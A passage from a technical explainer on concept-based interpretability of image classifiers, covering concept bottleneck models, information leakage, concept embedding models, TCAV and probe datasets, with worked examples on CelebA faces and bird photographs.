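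For men, the most effective change was a pointy nose, a label that Lu and Zhong class as subjective. The generator learned to draw whatever a classifier trained on CelebA's labels detects as pointy. If a man reads that he would have been called attractive with a pointier nose but doesn't see the generated photograph, he may picture a nose quite different from the one in it.

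## Concept bottleneck models built on CelebA

The attractiveness classifier in the last section computed its score without using the other 39 labels, so an explanation built from those labels could only reconstruct the score afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, designed by Koh and colleagues, the decision depends only on the concept values. If the design works as intended, those values explain the decision without any reconstruction.

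### From photograph to concepts to decision

The model has two parts. The first turns a photograph into one number per concept, usually a probability. Suppose the concepts are grey hair, eyeglasses and bags under the eyes, and the first part outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 for a photograph of a man. The second part never receives the photograph. It combines the three numbers, for example like this:

score for "old" = 3 × grey hair + 0.5 × eyeglasses + 2 × bags − 2.5

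For this man the score is 2.7 + 0.05 + 1.4 − 2.5 = 1.65, which is above zero, so the model predicts "old". A user who sees in the photograph that his hair is blond can change 0.9 to 0, which lowers the score to −1.05 and changes the prediction to "young". Researchers call this an intervention. It is one of the main attractions of the design because it lets a user correct a decision without understanding the network.

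Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of the first part, which has already been trained. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and a setting controls how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final answer. Joint training rewards the first part for outputs that improve the final answer, even if this slightly distorts its concept values.

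### What a beard probability can reveal

Any vocabulary for faces is likely to be incomplete, and a bottleneck then either loses accuracy or lets extra information through. An extreme example shows how the second can happen. Suppose the only concept is "beard", the task is to tell old men from young ones, and the first part of the model gives these outputs:

| Men in the photographs (250 of each) | Predicted probability of a beard |
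|---|---|
| Young, bearded | 0.95 |
| Old, bearded | 0.80 |
| Young, clean-shaven | 0.05 |
| Old, clean-shaven | 0.20 |

The differences are plausible because a grey beard stands out less against the skin, and creases on an older chin look a little like stubble. All 1,000 answers about beards are correct when rounded to yes or no.

Half the bearded men are old, and so are half the clean-shaven ones. Someone who knew only which men had beards would get 500 of the 1,000 ages right. But the second part of the model can learn that a beard probability between 0.1 and 0.9 means "old" and get all 1,000 right, because information about age has leaked through the value for "beard".

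Leakage makes the explanation misleading, because a user who reads "beard: 0.80" will assume that the beard counted towards "old", when it was the network's slight uncertainty about the beard that did. It also means that a correct edit can make the answer wrong. If the user sees that an old man plainly has a beard and changes 0.80 to 1, the model switches its answer from "old" to "young".

Rounding the probabilities before the second part receives them would stop the leak in this example, but accuracy would fall to 50%.

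### Early evidence from digits, knees and birds

In 2021 two groups showed that leakage happens in trained models. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but they had removed every four and five from the images. Both concepts were therefore always false, so a model that used only the concepts could do no better than 50% accuracy, yet theirs reached 69%.

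The two parts were trained sequentially, so the first part was not trained to help distinguish odd digits from even ones. The information still got through because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others, and the second part could use those differences.

Their second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The model had to predict whether at least two of three unrelated quantities were positive, but it had concept labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign, but otherwise it depends entirely on the third. A network given the two true labels scored 0.875 on AUC, the best possible value from those labels. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. The jointly trained bottleneck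 model scored 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried almost all the information about the third quantity that the task required.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, tested models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays using one of ten medical concepts at a time. Jointly trained models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 in the grade. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint models were using much more than the concept. Sequentially trained models also had lower errors than predictions from the true value for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, although Margeloiu and colleagues considered the two about equally good. These lower errors fit the finding of Mahinpei and colleagues that separate training reduces leakage without ending it.

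Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps for models that identify birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers acknowledge that heat maps may not suit this kind of model, so this evidence is weaker than the error figures.

### 256 classes from eight face labels

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known remedy for an incomplete concept vocabulary and tests it on CelebA. For the test, the researchers constructed a face task for which the concepts were insufficient. They took the eight CelebA attributes whose yes/no labels were closest to an even split and treated each face's eight labels as a binary number, which gave 2⁸ = 256 classes. A face labelled 10101101, for example, belongs to class 173. The models received only six of the eight attributes as concepts.

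Knowing the first six labels narrows the answer to four classes. If they are 101011, the face belongs to class 172, 173, 174 or 175. If the two hidden attributes were evenly split and unrelated to each other and to the visible six, a model given only the correct values of the six visible attributes could reach at most 25% accuracy.

| Model | What the second part receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
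| Bottleneck with rounded concepts | 6 yes-or-no answers | 24.2% |
| Bottleneck with probabilities | 6 probabilities | 25.1% |
| Hybrid | 6 concept values and 90 unlabelled numbers | 30.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 6 groups of 16 numbers | 30.6% |
| Same network without concept labels | 96 unlabelled numbers | 26.8% |

The hidden attributes must be partly predictable from the visible ones, which raises the real limit well above 25%. If the limit were 25%, the first model would have to get all six visible labels right on 97% of faces to reach 24.2%. If it got each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all six right on 53% of faces and score about 13%. So the hidden attributes can't be the only obstacle, even though the first two results are close to 25%.

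The paper doesn't name the eight attributes, but judging by CelebA's label frequencies, they are probably "attractive", "mouth slightly open", "smiling", "wearing lipstick", "high cheekbones", "male", "heavy make-up" and "wavy hair". The last two are the least evenly split, so they are probably the hidden ones. Most people who wear heavy make-up also wear lipstick, so "heavy make-up", if hidden, would be fairly easy to guess from "wearing lipstick".

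Scores above 25% therefore don't prove leakage or show that the six attributes are good concepts. The classes are built from the labels, so each concept is part of the answer by definition, whatever it means to people. One annotator's private idea of "fresh-faced" would work as well here as "smiling", as long as a network could learn to reproduce her labels.

Choosing attributes by how evenly they split the images also favours disputed ones. If the list above is right, only two of its attributes, "male" and "mouth slightly open", are among the twelve on which Wu and colleagues' two annotators reached 95% agreement. "High cheekbones", on which they disagreed most, is probably one of the six concepts. Eyeglasses and hats, which people recognise reliably, are too rare to be chosen.

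Low accuracy on this task is equally hard to interpret. A model that got each of the eight labels right 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right on only about 30% of faces. The researchers also used only every twelfth photograph, which left about 46 training images per class on average, and shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. The network without concept labels had no bottleneck to limit its accuracy and still reached only 26.8%. The concept embedding model probably did better because it was trained on six of the eight labels separately, whereas the other network had to work them out from arbitrary class numbers.

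### Wider channels

Both models that scored above 30% let more information reach the decision. In the hybrid model, the second part receives 90 extra numbers that have no labels. These numbers are often called a residual channel because they are meant to carry whatever the concepts leave out.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts barely changed the hybrid model's accuracy, which suggests that its decisions relied mostly on the unlabelled numbers. The list of concepts may therefore be accurate but explain very little about those decisions. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that adding a spare channel doesn't stop the named concepts from carrying extra information. The channel they added for their missing third quantity did not reliably learn it, and sometimes carried information about the other two.

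A concept embedding model ties the extra capacity to the concepts. For each concept it computes two lists of 16 numbers from the photograph, one for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent. It then mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

concept's numbers = p × (list for "present") + (1 − p) × (list for "absent")

If the model gives "smiling" a probability of 0.1 but the user sees a smile, the user can change the probability to 1. The second part then receives only the "present" list. During training, the researchers made such corrections at random a quarter of the time to teach the model to respond to them. It did so on CelebA, and it outperformed the ordinary bottleneck models when users supplied many correct values.

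But the network computes both lists from the photograph, so two smiling people get different "present" lists, and the differences can reflect features unrelated to smiling, such as wavy hair. The user sees one probability, while the decision depends on 16 numbers. In the bird version of the model, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a concept's numbers clustered by species, even among images with the same value for that concept. They present this as a sign of rich meaning, but it is a drawback for an explanation because the numbers for "has white wings" then also give the second part of the model information about the species.

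The model also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottleneck models did. The researchers suggest that even the wrong list contains useful information about the task. This tolerance protects against careless users, but it also means the decision depends less on the concept than users would infer from the display.

### "Attractive" as a concept for "attractive"

Some CelebA tasks use a single attribute as the answer and the rest as concepts, which is closer to a question that somebody might ask. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, give "attractive" as their target and describe the remaining attributes as the concepts. Their method puts the concepts in order of usefulness so that a user can correct the most informative ones first. It repeatedly picks the concept with the highest value of

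score = (information about the target) − (average information shared with the concepts already picked)

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. For two yes-or-no labels, it cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.6931, and it reaches that value only if each label is yes for half the images and one label determines the other.

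The paper ranks CelebA concepts by their mutual information with the target label, "attractive". "Attractive" itself comes first, with 0.6928. A label's mutual information with itself depends only on how often it applies, and this score follows from CelebA labelling about 51.25% of faces attractive. "Heavy make-up" comes second, with 0.1205.

The second and third places confirm that the target is "attractive" itself. Once "attractive" has been picked, every other concept shares exactly as much information with it as with the target, so all the remaining concepts score zero. Second place went to "five o'clock shadow", which has almost no information about the target (0.0020) but comes first in CelebA's alphabetical list, so the program probably took the first of the tied concepts. "Young" is third. It shares 0.0808 with the target and an average of 0.0404 with the two concepts already picked.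 The average is half the first figure because "young" shares 0.0808 with "attractive" and almost nothing with "five o'clock shadow".

The ranking alone could be a mistake in the appendix, but the results also refer to 40 concepts, and CelebA has only 39 attributes besides the target, so the model probably had the target among its concepts. Chen, Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on CelebA becomes nearly perfect after three corrections, which makes the other 37 concepts "effectively redundant". This would be expected if the first correction tells the model whether the face is labelled attractive.

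It would also explain why, without corrections, the model was almost as accurate with its first eight concepts (79.4%) as with all forty (79.6%). A model that predicts "attractive" in its first part only has to copy that prediction in its second. The CelebA results therefore can't show that a few concepts suffice to explain attractiveness. The bird results don't have this problem, because the model there predicts the species, which isn't one of the concepts. Some bird concepts also score about 0.693, but only because about half the birds have them and the species determines every concept label.

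The rest of the ranking still shows how much each attribute reveals about "attractive" in CelebA's own labels. As a share of the 0.6928 needed to determine that label, "heavy make-up" and "wearing lipstick" provide about 17% each, "young" and "male" about 12% each, "big nose" 6%, "pointy nose" 4% and "high cheekbones" under 2%. Combinations of attributes could reveal more than these figures suggest, but overlapping attributes, such as make-up and lipstick, could reveal less than the sum of their shares. Repeating the experiment without "attractive" among the concepts would show how well the other 39 together predict it.

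### Checking the features behind each concept

The tests so far examine the model's outputs. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examine its internal filters. They sort filters that tend to be active together into 16 groups, then measure whether the filters in a group are linked to the same concept (coherence) and what share of a concept's relevant filters is in its main group (coverage).

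On CelebA, coherence was about 0.79 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.78 for a concept embedding model. Coverage was only 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, so about five sixths of the filters relevant to a typical concept lay outside its main group. Both models predicted about 91% of the concept labels correctly, which shows that a model can predict concepts accurately from scattered features.

Overlap between CelebA's attributes may partly explain the scattered filters. A filter that responds to red lips will correlate positively with "wearing lipstick" and "heavy make-up" and negatively with "male", but it can belong to only one group. Low coverage therefore doesn't prove that a concept is badly learned.

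Huang and colleagues also trained a model with an extra penalty that encourages filters to form distinct groups. Coverage on CelebA rose to 0.21, and accuracy did not suffer. They then blanked out the background of the photographs:

| Model on CelebA | Relative drop in concept accuracy | Relative drop in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 3.9% | 41.3% |
| Concept embedding | 3.3% | 49.7% |
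| Bottleneck with grouped filters | 2.8% | 30.4% |

The concept embedding model lost less concept accuracy than the ordinary one but more task accuracy, as one would expect if its decision also used information about the background that its concept probabilities don't show. The evidence is weak, though, because each figure comes from a single training run, and a photograph with a blank background is unlike anything in the training data.

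Grouping the filters seems to have little downside, but Huang and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't establish that a concept rests on the right visual evidence, because the score may reflect attributes that occur together. Even a coherent group of filters for "high cheekbones" could be detecting smiles.

### An audit on birds

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues carried out a more thorough check in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). They studied the standard test for bottleneck models, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They first tested classifiers that received only the annotators' labels for 112 concepts in each photograph. These classifiers identified the species 37.5% of the time at best, whereas bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%.

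Part of the gap comes from the labels. Most researchers follow Koh and colleagues in giving every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A bird can therefore be labelled as having "red legs" even when its legs are under water. These labels match the annotators' judgements of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that predicts them almost perfectly must be recognising the species and inferring the leg colour from it.

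Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions go through the concepts by training a simple classifier to identify the species from the model's concept probabilities alone. With concept labels for individual photographs, the concept embedding model was right 67.5% of the time, but the simple classifier reached only 52.2% from its probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no reduced this to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% from the annotators' labels. The classifier reached 68.6% when given the model's hidden lists of numbers, so those lists contained the missing information. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 58.2% of the time, and the classifier reached 57.2% from its probabilities and 52.1% after rounding. The ordinary model's decisions did go through its concept values, but those values carried more information than the annotators' labels did.

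The researchers then limited how much of the picture each concept could depend on. When the network could use the whole bird, its concept values predicted the species with 72% accuracy. When each value had to come from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, species accuracy fell to 43%. Most of the extra information had therefore come from outside the patch. The restriction also lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%, and smaller patches lowered it further.

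Even then, the model often predicted concepts from the wrong part of the bird. With species-wide labels, it predicted concepts of the body, wings and tail mostly from patches on the head, which is the best guide to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced this problem but did not remove it.

In the last test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept names. The concept embedding model's probability for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen a different answer next to an almost identical list of concepts.

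CelebA's labels describe individual photographs, so face models are less likely to infer concepts from identity. They can still use other shortcuts, such as inferring lipstick from eye make-up. Blurring the lips and checking whether the value for "wearing lipstick" falls would test for this shortcut. The patch restriction would be harder to apply to faces because, although it suits earrings or a goatee, no small patch contains enough of a face to show whether it is oval.

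Saralajew and colleagues don't regard all extra information as a fault. They cite a later argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that a model with an incomplete concept vocabulary may need some leakage to be accurate and still respond well to corrections. That is reasonable if the aim is a good classifier, but a person who wants to know why a model judged her face as it did still needs to know how much of the decision the listed concepts account for.

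### Vocabularies written by machines

Collecting concept labels is expensive, and CelebA covers only the forty attributes its creators chose. "Label-free" bottleneck models avoid both problems. A language model generates a list of concepts for the task, and a network trained to match images with captions scores each photograph on them. For a perceived-age classifier, the list could include "smooth skin" and "deep forehead lines", which are not among CelebA's attributes.

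In the bird comparison by Chen, Lin and colleagues, a label-free model reached 74.1% accuracy, slightly above the 73.2% of their own model, which used human labels. They consider the label-free model's concepts less reliable for corrections, because nothing guarantees that a machine-scored concept matches what a person means by the same phrase. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test in which such concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after researchers deleted the part of the image that the concept describes.

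These models give up the evidence that people agree about the concepts. Human labels may be poor, but Wu and colleagues could measure how poor. Nobody has labelled any faces for a phrase that a language model has just written, so the machine's scores can't be checked against human labels. The phrases most useful for filling CelebA's gaps, such as "soft jawline", also describe matters of degree, on which annotators tend to disagree. The poor match on high cheekbones in Lu and Zhong's test suggests that machine scoring doesn't settle such cases.

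Another option is to build the bottleneck from features the network has already learned, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and name them afterwards. Since the network computes these features anyway, a large enough set should lose little accuracy. The risk is instead that a name describes only part of what a feature responds to. If a feature responds to smiles, raised cheeks and bright lighting together but is named "smiling", a user who corrects "smiling" also changes the other two.

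Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a use for leakage that combines the two approaches. If a model does much better with probabilities than with yes-or-no values, its list of concepts is probably incomplete, and experts can examine the probabilities to see whether a concept should be split. In the example of the bearded men, they might notice that the beards scoring 0.80 are mostly grey and add "grey beard" to the list. This works because people already use the phrase "grey beard". If the faces with unusual scores had differed in jaw proportions instead, the experts might have seen that a concept was missing without being able to name it.

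## Testing a gender classifier for sideburns

Bottleneck models need concept labels during training, but developers train most networks without them. To find out whether such a network uses a concept, researchers often fit concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method works on any trained network and any concept that researchers can collect example images for. But when researchers applied it to a network that classifies faces by gender, their vector for "sideburns" responded to beards.

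### From example images to a direction

To test for sideburns, an investigator collects photographs of people with sideburns and comparison photographs, usually random ones. In one test by Kim and colleagues, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

Each layer of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers. The investigator picks a layer and trains a linear classifier to find a flat boundary between the lists for faces with sideburns and those for comparison faces. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the lists for faces with sideburns.

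Suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to hair on the chin and one that responds to hair in front of the ears. Faces with sideburns average (5, 4) and the comparison faces average (1, 1). If both groups spread evenly around their averages, the boundary between them is perpendicular to the line connecting the two averages. That line runs 4 along the first axis and 3 along the second, so dividing by its length, 5, gives the vector (0.8, 0.6).

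The investigator then calculates how fast the network's score for a class, such as "male", changes as the layer's activity moves in this direction:

S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

The v values are the entries of the vector, and each g is the rate at which the "male" score rises with that unit. These rates usually differ from face to face. If they are 2 and −1 for one man, S is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so a small step towards "sideburns" raises his score. If they are −1 and 1 for another man, S is −0.2, and the same step lowers it. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, summarises the results for the whole class:

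TCAV score = (images in the class for which S is above 0) / (all images in the class)

If S is positive for 70 of 100 men, the TCAV score is 0.7. A concept irrelevant to the class should score about 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a concept can score 1 while barely changing the output.

Kim and colleagues used this method to confirm that "striped" matters for zebras and "red" for fire engines in two widely used image classifiers. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither classifier had a label for a person's sex.

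### A sideburns vector that finds beards

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, trained a network that classified CelebA photographs as male or female with 98.6% accuracy. They then fitted vectors for other CelebA attributes. They looked for the part of the photograph that each vector responded to by moving a black patch across the image and recording how the concept's score changed.

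The vectors for facial hair all classified their own concept with more than 80% accuracy, but the maps for "sideburns" never picked out sideburns, only beards in general, and the maps for "goatee" and "mustache" rarely distinguished the two. Many researchers would take the vectors' accuracy as evidence that the network had learned those concepts. Lucieri and colleagues instead think it very likely that the network had learned a general representation of facial hair, because telling one style from another would not help it separate men from women.

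That reading is plausible, but correlated labels could produce the same result even if the network represents sideburns separately. Suppose that 90 of 100 faces with sideburns also have beards, compared with 15 of 100 comparison faces. A vector that detects only beards would classify 90 + 85 = 175 of the 200 faces correctly, or 87.5%. Detecting the sideburns themselves would add little to the linear classifier's accuracy. Lucieri and colleagues don't say how they chose their comparison faces, so we can't rule this out from the accuracy figure.

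Errors in CelebA's labels may also have contributed, since Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about sideburns on 105 of 1,000 images. Random errors would mostly make the vector less accurate, but the errors would turn it towards beards only if the labellers had often marked bearded men without sideburns as having them.

A faulty localisation method seems a less likely explanation. CelebA has no outlines of sideburns to check the maps against, but Lucieri and colleagues also tested their methods on artificial images of geometric shapes. On those images, the patch method covered on average up to 68% of a concept's area, compared with 38% for a gradient-based alternative, though its maps also included much of the surroundings. A patch 30 pixels wide could easily cover part of a beard along with a sideburn, but that should blur the two together rather than leave the sideburns out. The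 black patch may also cause errors of its own, perhaps because it looks like dark hair.

A better test would fit a vector to separate bearded men with sideburns from bearded men without them. If the vector did no better than chance on new photographs, that would support Lucieri and colleagues' interpretation. If it did well, the network must preserve the distinction, and the original vector failed to capture it. Kim and colleagues had already proposed such "relative" vectors, which directly compare two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair.

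The results for other attributes are also hard to interpret. The maps for "lipstick" reliably highlighted the lips, but Lucieri and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something more abstract about male and female lips. The maps can't show whether this is true, because lip colour and lip shape are in the same place. The gradient method also often highlighted the cheeks, which could be an error or a sign that the vector responds to other make-up too.

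For "bald", the patch maps covered the forehead and bald areas almost perfectly, but the vector often classified hats as baldness. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network had difficulty learning what a hat is. It may instead have learned to detect whether any hair is visible on top of the head, which would group bald men with people in hats. That property has no label in CelebA and no common word in English.

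### Decodable but not used

The maps trace the concept's score back to the photograph, so they don't show whether the "male" output depends on the concept. A concept is *decodable* if a classifier can detect it from the network's internal activity. Early layers preserve much of the detail in a photograph, so a classifier may detect sideburns there even if later layers discard that information.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used a network that classifies photographs of skin to demonstrate this problem. None of its training images contained a microscope lens artefact, so it can't have learned to associate the artefact with melanoma. The researchers added the artefact to some of the melanoma images in a separate test set. A linear probe, the kind of classifier used to derive a concept vector, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance of 18 concepts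 and diagnoses. This share rose with the correlation between the artefact and melanoma in the test images, although the network stayed the same.

Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activity each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. ICON detected the lens in the early layers, but the signal faded in later ones, and the estimate for the last two was less than 1%. In a second network, which the researchers had trained to rely on the lens, the signal lasted to the output.

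Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on simulated images, where they could measure each concept's true importance by changing it in the simulator. Only 15 of 100 candidate concepts influenced the networks. ICON's error in the next-to-last layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, one standard statistical method did slightly better. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns their shared variation to whichever contributes more, so the result for sideburns and beards would still depend on that rule.

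A vector can also have the wrong name. In the two-unit example, suppose the network's "male" score rises only with hair on the chin, not with hair in front of the ears. The rates are then 2 and 0 for every face, so S is always 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The TCAV score for "sideburns" is 1, the maximum, although the network does not use sideburns.

This kind of error may be common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted vectors for 148 kinds of object, such as "horse", in a general image network. For each kind, they then fitted a second vector, using as positive examples 50 images that the first vector had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second "horse" vector therefore had no horses among its examples. The second vectors still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing.

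The two vectors for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from things that appear with the object, such as the pasture around a horse. Some of the false positives may have contained animals that look like horses, so the second vectors probably encode more than scenery.

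The researchers also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the accuracy of standard vectors fell from 83% to 55%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the altered images looked unnatural. Replacing backgrounds would also do little to separate sideburns from the beard that accompanies them, because both are on the face.

### What the controls can show

Any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the vector many times, typically 500, with different random comparison images, and keeping it only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In their zebra test, this removed some misleading vectors for "dotted". The control guards against chance findings, but a "sideburns" vector that detects beards would pass it, because beards accompany sideburns in every fit. More comparison images would not solve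 the problem either. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that a vector's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. Four times as many would halve its typical deviation, but the vector would still detect beards.

Balanced examples can separate a concept from a property that accompanies it. Suppose the investigator compares men with sideburns, who still average (5, 4) in the two-unit layer, with equally bearded men without sideburns, who average (5, 1). The vector becomes (0, 1). S is now 0 for the network that ignores hair in front of the ears. In a real network, small fluctuations would bring the TCAV score to about 0.5. Balancing works only for properties the investigator has thought of, and it requires enough photographs of the rarer combinations.

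It is unclear how correlated two concepts can be before a vector for one of them becomes unreliable. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified known concepts consistently until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and then did worse. If a similar limit applies to faces, "smiling" and "high cheekbones" exceed it, with a correlation of 0.683 in CelebA.

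*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) presents a method for correcting concept vectors after they have been computed. In CelebA, the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both mostly appear in photographs of men. The method adjusts such vectors until they are perpendicular, which makes it easier to add or remove one concept without affecting the other. This makes sense for beards and neckties, but applied to "beard" and "sideburns", it could produce two separate directions even if the network has only one feature for both.

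To show that a network uses a concept, an investigator has to change the concept and check whether the output changes. TCAV does this on a small scale inside the network, but if its concept vector mixes sideburns with beards, TCAV changes both.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions from the test images to measure how much each network relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements, but people who saw heat maps of the same networks correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

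Captions, however, are easy to isolate. The researchers could scramble every pixel outside the caption to get examples that contained only the caption. But scrambling the beard in a photograph also damages the sideburns, although an image generator can try to redraw the face with only one of them changed.

Even a correctly named vector may be unreliable for a single image. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) examines transformers, a common type of network that processes images and text in small pieces called tokens. It found that many tokens labelled as containing a concept scored no differently from tokens without it, and that the reliable signal was in the highest scores. A middling score for "sideburns" may therefore be little evidence of whether a face has them.

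### One network, two explanations

The choice of photographs also matters for other concept-based methods. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two different "probe datasets" to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A probe dataset is the set of labelled images that an investigator uses to look for concepts, and it can differ from the network's training images.

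The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with the Pascal dataset. With Pascal, "dog" was also important for cornfields, possibly because 12% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images. A method that names individual units of the network gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

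Concept activation vectors also differed between the datasets. For 32 concepts that both datasets label, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, even though each vector detected its concept well within its own dataset. The datasets may not account for all of this difference, because two vectors fitted to separate halves of one dataset would also differ somewhat. In a layer with many units, very different boundaries can separate the same small set of images.

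Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. For a face network trained on CelebA, an investigator can follow this advice by using CelebA as the probe dataset too. But the explanation may then fail for passport photographs, where fewer people wear heavy make-up or smile.

Concepts were also often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, as measured by normalised average precision. This score is higher the more consistently a classifier ranks images with a property above those without it, adjusted for how common the property is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a standard set of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, but one explanation of it used five concepts that all scored lower, including "toilet"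 (39.9%) and "bathtub" (11.1%).

If a network detects bathrooms better than it detects bathtubs, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by finding the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strict, because several weak cues can be reliable when combined. A majority vote of five independent cues that are each right 70% of the time is right about 84% of the time. A face network could likewise classify gender reliably by combining several properties that it detects poorly.

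### Eight concepts or thirty-two

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten photographs. Most participants ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Each tick changed the scores of four possible scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as the participant's prediction of the network's answer. A comparison group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

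| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants who ticked all the concepts correctly would have been right every time, because the researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the network's answer. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore made more than a third of the participants' predictions wrong, even with the shortest list. The concept lists had at most a small advantage over example images, and results varied widely between participants.

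Participants also chose which of five explanation lengths they preferred, after seeing how often explanations of each length were correct. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32. That limit rests mainly on preference, since predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8.

Chen and colleagues' explanations of attractiveness use 39 labels, which exceeds this limit. The limit comes from a study of scenes, so the right number for faces is unknown. An explanation of a face would normally list the concepts the system had found, so the reader wouldn't have to mark which ones were present. But a reader who wants to check the explanation must still judge noses and cheekbones, and people disagree about those more than about whether a room contains a bed.

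### Concepts that annotators left out

A short list is useful only if it contains what the network responds to. *FaCT* describes a network that computes its answers from features found by a sparse autoencoder, so it certainly uses them. The researchers compared some of these features with PartImageNet, a dataset in which people had outlined the parts of objects. The network had features for a ship's mast, a helmet and the grass around an animal, but the dataset had no outlines for them. The outlines for a minivan were too coarse to match a feature for its windows.

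These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how many features lack a matching outline. The features in these examples already had common names, so the annotators' list was incomplete for reasons other than a lack of vocabulary. For faces, a list might be incomplete both for such reasons and because some features have no name.

*FaCT* therefore measures a feature's consistency without human-drawn outlines, using a separate image network to check whether the regions that activate the feature resemble each other. In a user study, the scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings of how interpretable the features were. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 participants and above 0.4 for 33 of them. A consistent feature still needs a name. When the researchers used an automatic tool to name some features, its names for two of them, "balls" and "jerseys", were close to the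 researchers' own descriptions, but it gave the name "flexible" to one they had described as limbs.

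## Finding features with generated faces instead of words

An explanation can show a feature before anyone has named it. If a computer redraws a woman's face with one thing changed, and an age classifier then gives a different answer, she can see what mattered even if she has no word for it. Bjøru and colleagues used such pictures, called *counterfactual images*, to test labels they had already chosen. *Explaining in Style* presents StylEx, a method that looks for the features first and leaves viewers to name them. Like Kumar and colleagues' simile classifiers, StylEx uses examples where people may lack a word.

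### Training a generator on one classifier

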